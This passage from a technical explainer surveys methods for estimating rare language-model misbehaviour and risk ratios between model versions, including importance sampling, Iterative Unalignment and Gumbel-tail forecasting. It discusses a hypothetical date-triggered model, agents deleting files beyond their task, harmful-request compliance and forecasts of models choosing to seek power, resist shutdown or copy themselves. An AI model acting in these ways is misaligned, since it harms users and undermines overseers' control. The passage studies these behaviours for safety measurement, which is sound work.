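| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

When the loss penalizes errors in either direction equally, splitting does better on the 1-layer and 4-layer models, and Parulekar and Liu call the 2-layer result a tie. The tie is due to the hexadecimal prompts, without which splitting's average loss on that model would be 19 and QLD's 52. When the loss penalizes underestimates more (α = 2), QLD does better on all three models, because its estimates tend to be too high, which this loss penalizes only lightly, while splitting makes some severe underestimates.

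QLD's advantage at α = 2 therefore comes partly from a bias toward overestimating probabilities, which is safe for an auditor. This bias isn't safe in a risk ratio, because overestimating p0 makes the ratio too small and overestimating p1 makes it too large.

The average at α = 1.5 also combines rare and very rare tokens, on which the methods performed differently. For tokens with a probability above about 5 in 10 million, QLD had the lower loss on the 2-layer model (15 against 89) and the 4-layer model (10 against 31), while splitting had a slightly lower loss on the 1-layer model. For tokens below about 5 in a billion, splitting had a much lower loss on all three. These results favor QLD at a baseline probability of 1 in a million, and QLD also needs much less compute.

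Neither method reliably indicates when its estimate is wrong. Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 combinations of token, model and prompt type. Repeated estimates typically agreed to within about 25%. But the log error, averaged over the five runs, varied widely between tokens. Its standard deviation was 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD and 0.7 to 3.1 for splitting, which means the error typically differed from token to token by a factor of between 4 and more than 1,000. Getting the same answer from a second run is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is accurate.

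### Estimating without samples

Both activation methods learn only from ordinary prompts. Suppose the model that changes its behavior in 2032 has a feature that activates only when a prompt mentions that date. If none of the 65,536 sampled prompts mentions it, the feature will probably not appear in the activations, so extrapolating from them won't reveal it. Xu raises a similar concern about sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break activations down into meaningful features. If the training data contain no catastrophic prompt, the autoencoder may not learn the features that would predict a catastrophe.

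An estimator could avoid this by working from the model's weights. Xu describes an approach that starts with a formula for the distribution of inputs, uses the weights to calculate the approximate distribution of activations after the first layer, and repeats this for each later layer until it reaches the output. The grader can be a neural network too, in which case its layers come after the model's.

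Xu considers the approach fundamentally flawed in this form, partly because it keeps no record of how earlier layers computed their results. In his example, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, which gives "yes" half the time. The next layer computes the same function and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but an estimator that doesn't account for the repeated computation would treat the answers as independent coin flips and put the probability of agreement at 50%.

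The general problem is at least NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that gives accurate estimates for every possible network. Xu wants only to distinguish a harmless model from one that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe, and he expects their probabilities of doing so to differ so much that rough estimates would be enough. Rough estimates would be much less useful for attributing an incident to a new release that made the incident twice or even 20 times as likely.

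Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC got a version of this approach to work on a much simpler kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They studied multilayer perceptrons, which alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function. The weights were random and the inputs normally distributed. Their method estimates the expected output without running the network on any inputs. It tracks the mean and covariance of the activations from layer to layer, along with further quantities that measure how far their distribution departs from a normal one.

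One test estimated the probability of a rare event, a value above 3 in the last hidden layer, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For probabilities of about 2 in a million, its relative error was under 30%, which direct sampling would need more than 6 million runs to match. The method outperformed all the alternatives in the test for probabilities down to nearly 2 in 100 million.

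These results depend on the weights being random. Training gives weights a structure that the method doesn't take into account, and Wu and colleagues say they have good guarantees only for untrained networks. The public contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* also uses random networks. ARC studies very small trained models too. One has only 432 parameters, and ARC's *AlgZoo* says that using its weights to produce an estimate as accurate as random sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

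### From one token to a misbehavior

QLD and activation splitting work on trained language models, but researchers have tested them only on the benchmark's tiny models, with random prompts and single-token outputs. No one has shown that either method works on misbehavior that takes several steps, such as an agent listing a folder, deciding that some files are unnecessary and deleting them.

If an investigator chose "rm", the Unix command for deleting files, as the target token, the estimate would include legitimate uses of the command and miss files deleted in other ways, for instance with a Python script. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one specific token could simply filter it out.

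They also suggest extending the method to more complex behavior by having a second model judge the output and treating its verdict as the target token. In their example, GPT-4 checks a program for bugs, and the target event is an answer ending in "YES". For file deletions, an investigator could have a grader model read the record of each agent run, then collect the grader's activations just before its verdict.

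This would have two practical advantages. QLD needs only a sample of prompts, not their probabilities, so it could use real conversations, which importance sampling over prompts usually can't. And the activations would come from the grader, so an outside investigator with an open grader wouldn't need the weights of the models under investigation.

Wu and Hilton didn't test the idea, and it may not save much. At $1 per agent run, 65,536 runs would cost about $65,000 per model. A developer who samples only conversations in which the model can change files could estimate the risk ratio to within a factor of two by direct sampling with 84,000 runs per model, about 28% more.

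The grader's activations may also contain little information about how close the agent came to deleting anything. If an agent considers deleting a folder but doesn't mention it, its record may look the same to the grader as that of an agent that never considered it. Extrapolation could then mainly measure how often the grader is uncertain, and the estimate might hardly change even if the agent became ten times more likely to delete files.

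## Sampling from a more misbehavior-prone version of the model

An investigator who has the exact prompt that preceded an incident can estimate its query-level probability, which depends only on the model's random sampling. Direct sampling was enough when AISI replayed the Mythos 5 attack because the model continued the attack often. If the probability is one in a million, the investigator can sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then use importance weights to correct for the alteration.

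### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five openly available models. Each model answered every request once with greedy sampling and then 10,000 times with random sampling. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

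| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model that refuses a request once may therefore still comply occasionally. A request with a query-level probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. If the grader made no mistakes, Llama-3.1-8B's query-level probability was probably around 1 in 10,000 or higher for a large share of the requests.

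Single answers can also hide differences between models. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, which would suggest a risk ratio of 1. But after more than about 1,000 answers per request, Llama had responded harmfully to more of the requests than Qwen.

The experiment used more than 3 million answers per model but still couldn't distinguish a probability of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion.

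### How importance weights multiply

Importance sampling works for answers as it does for prompts, except that the proposal is a second model. If the original model assigns probability p(y) to an answer y and the proposal assigns it probability q(y), the answer's importance weight is p(y)/q(y).

Both probabilities are products of token probabilities, so the weight of an answer of L tokens is also a product:

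w(y) = p(y_1)/q(y_1) × p(y_2 | y_1)/q(y_2 | y_1) × … × p(y_L | y_1 … y_(L−1))/q(y_L | y_1 … y_(L−1))

Small mismatches compound in this product. Suppose the original model always chooses between two words with equal probability, while the proposal chooses the first word 55% of the time. Each token then multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.91 or by 0.5/0.45 ≈ 1.11. After 10 tokens, 97% of the weights are still between 0.5 and 2.

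After 1,000 tokens, the average weight is still exactly 1, but a typical weight is only about 0.007. Half of the average comes from fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, each with a weight of about 150 or more. An investigator who samples a few hundred answers will probably miss most of these answers and get an estimate that is much too low.

Researchers have the same problem when they train a language model on answers that a slightly different copy of it wrote. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with the length of the answer. On long agent runs, according to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the weights can span several orders of magnitude even when the mismatch at each token is small.

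In training, a common solution is to weight each token separately. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this reduces the variance but introduces a bias, because it ignores how likely the original model was to write the preceding tokens. An investigator who wants the probability of a whole answer needs the product of all the token weights.

Only tokens that the model writes add factors to the product, so a long prompt isn't a problem. In a conversation or agent run, the probabilities of user messages and tool responses cancel out, as long as users and tools respond to both models in the same way.

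### What effective sample size reveals

Effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 100 answers with equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, it is about 4, because the estimate depends mostly on that one answer. In the two-word example, the effective sample size is about 37% of the actual sample size for answers of 100 tokens. For answers of 1,000 tokens, about 23,000 samples give an effective sample size of 1.

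Uneven weights only matter among the answers that count as the misbehavior, since the others contribute nothing to the estimate. Let r be the share of the proposal's answers that are misbehaviors, and v the effective sample size of those answers divided by their number. For N sampled answers, a formula in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, is equivalent to:

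relative standard error = √((1/(r·v) − 1)/N)

Suppose a model deletes files in one in a million runs on a certain prompt, and a proposal deletes them in half of its runs. If v is 0.1, the investigator needs 1,900 runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with 100 million for direct sampling. With a proposal that misbehaves in every run but has a v of 0.001, the investigator would need about 100,000 runs. A good proposal therefore misbehaves often and in the same ways and proportions as the original model, so maximizing the rate of misbehavior alone is a poor strategy.

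A high effective sample size can be misleading here, as it can in prompt searches. Suppose half of the original model's deletions use a shell command and half use a Python script, while the proposal almost always uses the command. The sampled weights may then be nearly equal, which gives a high effective sample size, even though the estimate is only half the true value. Yang and colleagues therefore use effective sample size to tune their proposals, but not as proof of accuracy.

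### Savings near 1 in 10,000

Angell and colleagues create their proposal distribution by shifting the original model's activations while it writes. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers but also makes the importance weights more uneven. They use two techniques to keep the proposal distribution close to the original model.

- Mixing: the proposal draws each token from a blend of the two models' probabilities, α·p + (1 − α)·q. No token can then multiply the weight by more than 1/α.
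- Switching: the altered model writes only the first few tokens, and the original model finishes the answer. Every later token then has a factor of exactly 1.

Mixing alone doesn't limit the weight enough for long answers. With α = 0.5, each token can at most double the weight, but 20 tokens could still multiply it by about a million. Switching limits the number of tokens that can affect the weight. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the shift, the mixing proportion and the switching point, and apply the same settings to all the requests.

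Their estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with those from directly sampling 10,000 answers. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, directly sampling 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of finding a harmful one.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest of these events. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 10,000 samples will contain about one, and the exact 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also excludes every request where direct sampling found no harmful answer, so it doesn't test whether importance sampling is accurate for those requests.

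Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flatter users or make up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behavior.

Some estimates are far too small to confirm by direct sampling. For one harmful request, they were 5 × 10^-12 for Phi-4, 1.4 × 10^-7 for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Taken literally, these give Llama a risk ratio of 28,000 compared with Phi-4 and infinity compared with Qwen. Checking the Phi-4 estimate to within 10% by direct sampling would take 20 trillion answers. A tiny estimate may mean that the model almost never complies, or that the proposal complied in wordings the original model would hardly ever use and missed more natural ones.

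### Training a proposal for events down to 1 in a billion

Yang and colleagues point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the misbehavior to build and tune its proposal, and these are hard to get when the misbehavior is extremely rare. Their own method, Iterative Unalignment (September 2026), instead trains a copy of the model to raise a smooth score that tends to increase as the misbehavior becomes more likely. A penalty discourages the copy from departing from the original model at each token. Training strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size is below a target and relaxes the penalty when it is above.

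Testing such a method requires knowing the true probabilities. Measuring a 1-in-a-billion probability to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion runs. Yang and colleagues therefore chose events whose probabilities they could find with less computation. In their main test, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in a short continuation of a fixed prompt such as "Once upon a time".

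At every step of an ordinary run, the logits give the probability that the target token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears or the run ends gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that a run produces the token, even if it never appears. With about a million runs, the relative standard error for an event with a probability of 4 in a billion was 0.74%. This method works because a single token decides whether the event has occurred, so it can't be used for misbehavior that a grader has to recognize in a finished answer.

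The study covers 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The table shows how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. The figures are averages over single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million.

| Model and output length | Direct sampling | Iterative Unalignment, after training |
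|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 |
| GPT-2 Small, 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million | 1,445 |

Training the proposal takes much longer than drawing these few samples. Even so, the method was over 800 times faster than direct sampling on GPT-2 Small at all three lengths. At 50 tokens, an estimate took about 37 minutes of computing time on one graphics processor, compared with 25 days for direct sampling.

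The estimates are still rough. Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by the log error, which is 1 if an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. With 128 samples after training, the 95th percentile of the log error averaged 1.2 for GPT-2 Small events rarer than 1 in 10 million, so about 19 out of 20 estimates were within a factor of roughly 15 of the true probability. This is useful for judging whether a risk is negligible, but a 15-fold error in p0 alone could turn a risk ratio of 20 into 1.3 or 300.

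They use the 95th percentile because bad estimates can score well on the more common mean squared error. The squared relative error is 1 for an estimate of zero and 81 for an estimate ten times too high. For one token with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the method's estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by mean squared error this was its largest improvement over direct sampling.

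The savings were smaller for more complicated events. Yang and colleagues tested ten events in which three particular tokens had to appear, five with a fixed order and five with any order. After accounting for training, the largest saving was 35-fold for a fixed order and 11-fold for any order, in both cases for the rarest event. For the most common events, counting was much more efficient than training a proposal. When the tokens can come in any order, the proposal has to cover all six orders in roughly the right proportions. An agent can delete files in many more ways than that, so these results are probably a better guide to real misbehavior than the single-token results.

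The investigator also needs a suitable score. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest a score that rewards the delete command alone, since the event can't happen without it. They tried a simple version by training a proposal on one token and using it for events that required additional tokens. The errors grew as the events became less similar to what the score rewarded.

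### Sampling only from the original model

A different approach avoids token-by-token weights by having the original model write everything. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a method that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. It requires a numerical score φ for each answer and works as follows:

1. Have the model write an ordinary answer.
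2. Cut the answer at a random position and have the model rewrite everything after the cut.
3. Keep the new version if its score is at least as high. Otherwise, keep it with probability e^(β(φ_new − φ_old)), where β sets how strongly the procedure favors high scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

With β = 1, a rewrite that lowers the score by 2 has a 14% chance of replacing the old version. In the long run, this chain of answers visits each answer y in proportion to p(y)·e^(βφ(y)). The importance weight is therefore proportional to e^(−βφ(y)), which depends only on the score and not on the number of tokens. To find the constant of proportionality, Dorman and colleagues run chains with different values of β, so that the ranges of scores overlap, and combine them with ordinary samples.

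The method introduces its own error because consecutive answers in the chain share an opening. Thousands of steps may therefore provide only as much information as far fewer independent answers. With a large β, the chain can also get stuck on one extreme answer.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a children's story model with about 8 million parameters. They looked for stories with an unusually high reading age, which counts as a failure for such a model. According to a summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* for the ICML conference, 8 million generated texts were enough to study properties estimated to occur once in 100 trillion samples. Direct sampling with a similar number of tokens found few or no such examples.

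No independent measurement confirms the smallest probabilities. Dorman and colleagues compared their results with those from only the first half of each chain and found that some of the rarest estimates had changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

The chains also provide examples of the rare event. Many of the stories with the highest reading ages repeated one syllable dozens of times, which made the words very long. The model assigned these texts a fairly high probability, although no person would write them. An investigator could use such examples to check whether a rare event is the misbehavior of interest or nonsense that happens to fit the definition.

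Dorman and colleagues recommend replacing a yes-or-no verdict on misbehavior with a smoother score that correlates with the misbehavior, such as the number of suspicious words. Almost every answer gets the same yes-or-no verdict, so the verdict can't guide the chain toward misbehavior.

Yang and colleagues tried the method on five of their single-token events, using the same kind of score that guides their own training. For a token with a probability of 6 in 10,000, the estimate was within 3% of the true value. For a token with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000, the estimates from this method and from Iterative Unalignment were both about a third too low. The other three tokens had probabilities between 1.8 in a million and 1.4 in 100 million. The chains never produced them, so the method's estimates were zero, while Iterative Unalignment's were within 36% of the true values.

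The chains had about 38% more computing time than Iterative Unalignment, but Yang and colleagues used the same values of β for every event. Dorman and colleagues say the right values depend on the problem and usually take some experimentation to find, so careful tuning might have improved the result.

Liu and colleagues also sample only from the original model. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, uses the model's internal activations to judge which partly written answers are most likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shifts computing effort to those answers. Methods of this type split a partial answer's weight among its copies, which keeps the final estimate correct on average. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks.

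Such methods depend heavily on the signal used to choose which partial answers to copy. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that chose them by looking two tokens ahead. On ten events with probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, it was slightly less efficient than direct sampling, because copies of a few high-scoring openings displaced the others.

### Extrapolating from blends of two models

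Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use an altered model without any importance weights. They call their method Logit Path Extrapolation. At each token, they blend the logits of the original model and a variant that refuses less often:

blended logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × variant's logits

The blend ranges from the variant at α = 0 to the original model at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri count how often blends with different values of α comply with a harmful request. They observe that, once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α increases. They fit a line to the logarithms of the rates they can measure and extend it to α = 1.

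Suppose the blends comply in 32%, 10%, 3.2% and 1% of runs at α = 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of about 3.2 at each step, so three more steps give an estimate of 3.2 in 10,000 for the original model. If the log of the rate fell twice as fast after α = 0.7, the true probability would be 1 in 100,000, about 32 times lower, and we couldn't tell this from the measured rates. With 100 runs per blend, the 1% rate would also come from a single compliant run.

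Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. They divided the requests into those with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 runs and those with none, then tested how well each estimator could tell the two groups apart. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs.

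The test measured how often a request from the first group received a higher estimate than one from the second. This score depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The result therefore shows that the method is good at finding the requests that deserve more attention, but not that its probabilities are accurate enough for a risk ratio.

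The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling drew its answers directly from the variant, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable. The test therefore doesn't show which approach is better when both are well tuned.

### Access to model weights and long agent runs

Most of these methods require access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues shift the model's activations, Yang and colleagues train a modified copy, and Liu and colleagues read the activations as the model writes. Pernice and Aranguri need the logits of two related models at every token. Dorman and colleagues need only a score computed from the text and the ability to make the model continue a partly written answer.

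A developer can meet these requirements for its own models, but an outside investigator can usually meet them only for models with downloadable weights. A risk ratio that uses the predecessor as its baseline also requires access to that predecessor, which the developer may have retired. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only logits and the ability to write the beginning of an answer, which a developer could provide without releasing the weights.

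None of these studies reports results on long agent runs. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. They give formulas for extending their method to reasoning models and to conversations with several turns, but every token of reasoning adds a factor to the weight, even if the grader reads only the final answer. Yang and colleagues' longest outputs had 50 tokens, and Dorman and colleagues' had 100. If an agent writes 5,000 tokens with the same small mismatch at each token as in the two-word example, getting an effective sample size of 1 would take more than 10^21 runs.

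Switching might avoid this problem. An investigator could replay an agent's run up to the moment before it deleted the files, let the altered model write the next 20 tokens, and have the original model finish. The weight would then have only 20 factors that differ from 1, however long the run. But as with the Mythos 5 replay, this would estimate only the probability of a deletion from that moment on. The estimate could also be too low if the agent sometimes starts moving towards a deletion only after those 20 tokens.

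## Forecasting from a small set of queries to a large deployment

Sampling from an altered model gives an investigator the query-level probability for one prompt. Calculating a risk ratio over all conversations requires the average over the whole prompt distribution, and the riskiest prompts may be so uncommon that a test set contains none of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how risky these missing prompts are from the trend among the tested prompts. Anthropic's summary of the study compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

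### The Gumbel-tail method

An ordinary safety test records only whether the model misbehaved on each query. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's query-level probability, which they call its elicitation probability. It is informative even if the model never misbehaves during the test. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 10^-6 gives a score of −2.63, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.37, and a probability of 0.99 gives 4.60. The score has no upper limit, so extending a straight line through the scores can never produce a probability above 1.

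Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line among the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that falls exponentially, so the logarithm of the tail probability follows a straight line. To argue that query scores belong to this type, Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They don't prove it, but they check whether the forecasts work.

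Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and solving for Q(n) gives the forecast:

−ln n = a·Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper's formula has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, but the minus sign doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) use the plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, an independent test of the method. The investigator converts the forecast score back into a probability by calculating e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

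Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. In a test set of 1,000 queries, these ten range from about the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000.

### A worked example

Suppose the query at the top 1 in 100 has a probability of 10^-6 and the query at the top 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 10^-5. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −6 and −5. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm by the same factor, here 5/6. Two more tenfold increases take the logarithm from −5 to −4.17 and then to −3.47, so the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 is 10^-3.47, or about 3.4 × 10^-4. The last column gives the results for a second measurement of 2 × 10^-5 instead.

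| Position | Second measurement 10^-5 | Second measurement 2 × 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 10^-5 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.8 × 10^-5 | 2.1 × 10^-4 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^-3 |
| Top 1 in 10 million | 3.9 × 10^-3 | 1.7 × 10^-2 |

Doubling one measured probability roughly quadruples the forecast for 100,000 queries. The sign of b affects the forecast even more. In the first case, where a is about −12.6 and b is about −37.8, the formula as printed would give a probability of 0.98 instead of 3.4 × 10^-4.

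### Which forecasts can serve as p1 or p0

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. One is worst-query risk, the highest query-level probability among n queries, which they estimate as the probability at Q(n). It can't serve as p1 or p0, because it doesn't depend on how often users send such queries. Suppose the old model deletes files half the time on 1 prompt in a million, and the new model deletes them half the time on 100 prompts in a million. Over ten million queries, worst-query risk is almost certainly 0.5 for both models, even though the new one deletes files 100 times as often.

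Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose query-level probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. It is a probability over the query distribution, so it can serve as p1 or p0 if the event is "a user sends a query on which the model misbehaves more than half the time". With greedy sampling, it equals the overall probability of the misbehavior. With random sampling, it leaves out failures on queries below the threshold, so a model with a 20-in-a-million chance of deleting files on every query has a behavior frequency of zero.

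Forecasts of behavior frequency can also be extremely sensitive to the measured probabilities when the threshold is far above them. In the worked example, doubling one measured value moves the point where the line reaches a probability of 0.5 from about 1 query in 10^18 to about 1 in 10^14, which raises the forecast frequency about 15,000-fold.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one misbehavior when the model answers each of n queries once. If the queries have query-level probabilities q_1 to q_n, it equals:

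1 − (1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × … × (1 − q_n)

Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw n query-level probabilities at random, using the test set for ordinary queries and the fitted line for queries riskier than any in the test set.

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure across the whole deployment. This definition pushes the risk ratio towards 1, as it did for a million conversations in the file-deletion example. The table shows how quickly this happens for average risks of 2 × 10^-5 and 10^-6 per query.

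| Queries | At least one failure, new model | At least one failure, old model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 1.0% | 18 |
| 100,000 | 86% | 9.5% | 9.1 |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.00005 |

The ratio in the last row is the right one for judging whether the company would have had any failure at all with the old model. It is useless for deciding whether the new model is to blame for one particular failure, because the new model still fails 20 times as often as the old one.

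An investigator can calculate the risk per query from the aggregate risk A over n queries with the formula 1 − (1 − A)^(1/n). For example, an aggregate risk of 18% over 10,000 queries gives a risk of 2 × 10^-5 per query. Once A rounds to 100%, the investigator can no longer recover the risk per query. Averaging the simulated query-level probabilities directly is simpler and gives an estimate of p1 or p0 for a deployment of any size.

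Much of that average may come from the extrapolated part of the line. In the worked example, queries beyond the top 1 in 1,000 contribute about 4 × 10^-8 to the average, compared with 2.4 × 10^-8 from queries between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000. If the second measurement is 2 × 10^-5, the extrapolated contribution triples to 1.2 × 10^-7.

### Accuracy on harmful requests

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used the queries to try to get harmful information from four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. To forecast worst-query risk, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

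The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set and estimates the extremes from its tail. The table shows average log errors.

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Same error as a factor | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | about 50 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 6 to 7 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | about 20 | 2.5 |

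The log-normal method does badly because it relies on typical queries, which carry little information about the extremes. It also underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

A minority of very bad forecasts account for much of the average error. Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average log error was 1.7, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The average log error fell from 2.0 to 1.3 as the test set grew from 100 queries to 1,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

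Of the three quantities, behavior frequency is the most useful for a risk ratio, and it also had the smallest error. But each topic had only 100,000 queries, so the forecasts could be checked only for frequencies of about 1 in 100,000 or higher. Averaging the forecasts from 1,000 random test sets halved the log error to 0.38, but an investigator with that many test sets could count the dangerous queries directly.

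In these tests, Jones and colleagues also avoided the hardest measurement, estimating a very small query-level probability by repeated sampling. Estimating a probability of 10^-6 this way takes millions of answers. For worst-query and aggregate risk, they instead calculated the probability that the model writes one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. For behavior frequency, they used the probability of a key word given the earlier part of that sentence.

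The probability of a fixed sentence is a poor basis for comparing two models. If a new model gives the same harmful information in different words, the probability of the old sentence falls, and the risk ratio makes the new model look safer than it is. Angell and colleagues propose replacing such handcrafted proxies with their importance sampling estimates, which cover any answer that a grader flags.

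Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test set would stay the highest. But 100 answers are too few to reliably detect a probability much below 1 in 100, so this result concerns queries that already produce the key word fairly often.

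One experiment comes close to comparing two forecasts, as a risk ratio does. Jones and colleagues had to choose which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. One model wrote better queries, but the other could write 10 to 100 times as many within the budget. Forecasts identified the model that would find the riskier query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

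### Forecasts of misaligned actions

The second set of tests used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts that assigned Claude 3.5 Sonnet a job and a personality, such as a practical assistant for sales or medicine. They asked it 107 questions, each with two possible answers. One of the two was misaligned, meaning that it involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For example, one question asked whether the model would accept or resist a temporary shutdown for updates. The query-level probability is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer.

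For the worst system prompt, the average log error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no prompt in the test set had raised the probability above 0.5, the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28. The two methods performed about equally well on averages and similar summaries over ten questions.

Forecasts of behavior frequency were much less accurate than worst-query forecasts. For the share of system prompts that made the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned answer, the average log error was 1.05, or a factor of 11. The worst-query probability is easier to forecast because, with only two answers, it is often close to its limit of 1. The frequency, which is needed to calculate a risk ratio, is not constrained in this way.

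Jones and colleagues note that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behavior on open-ended tasks. An agent that says it would accept a shutdown could act differently when it uses tools.

### Forecasting the worst unseen query

Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast without fitting a line. They had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each and estimated the query-level probability for each of the 7,725 versions. They used a random 30% as the test set and the remaining 70% as the deployment.

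If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

1 − F(τ)^n

They report that this formula gave reliable forecasts at different thresholds. The task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the test set. Nearly every request also had rewordings in both sets, so the "unseen" queries closely resembled queries in the test set.

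The formula can't extrapolate beyond the riskiest test query. With about 2,300 test queries and 5,400 new ones, the forecast is 90% if one test query exceeds the threshold and zero if none does.

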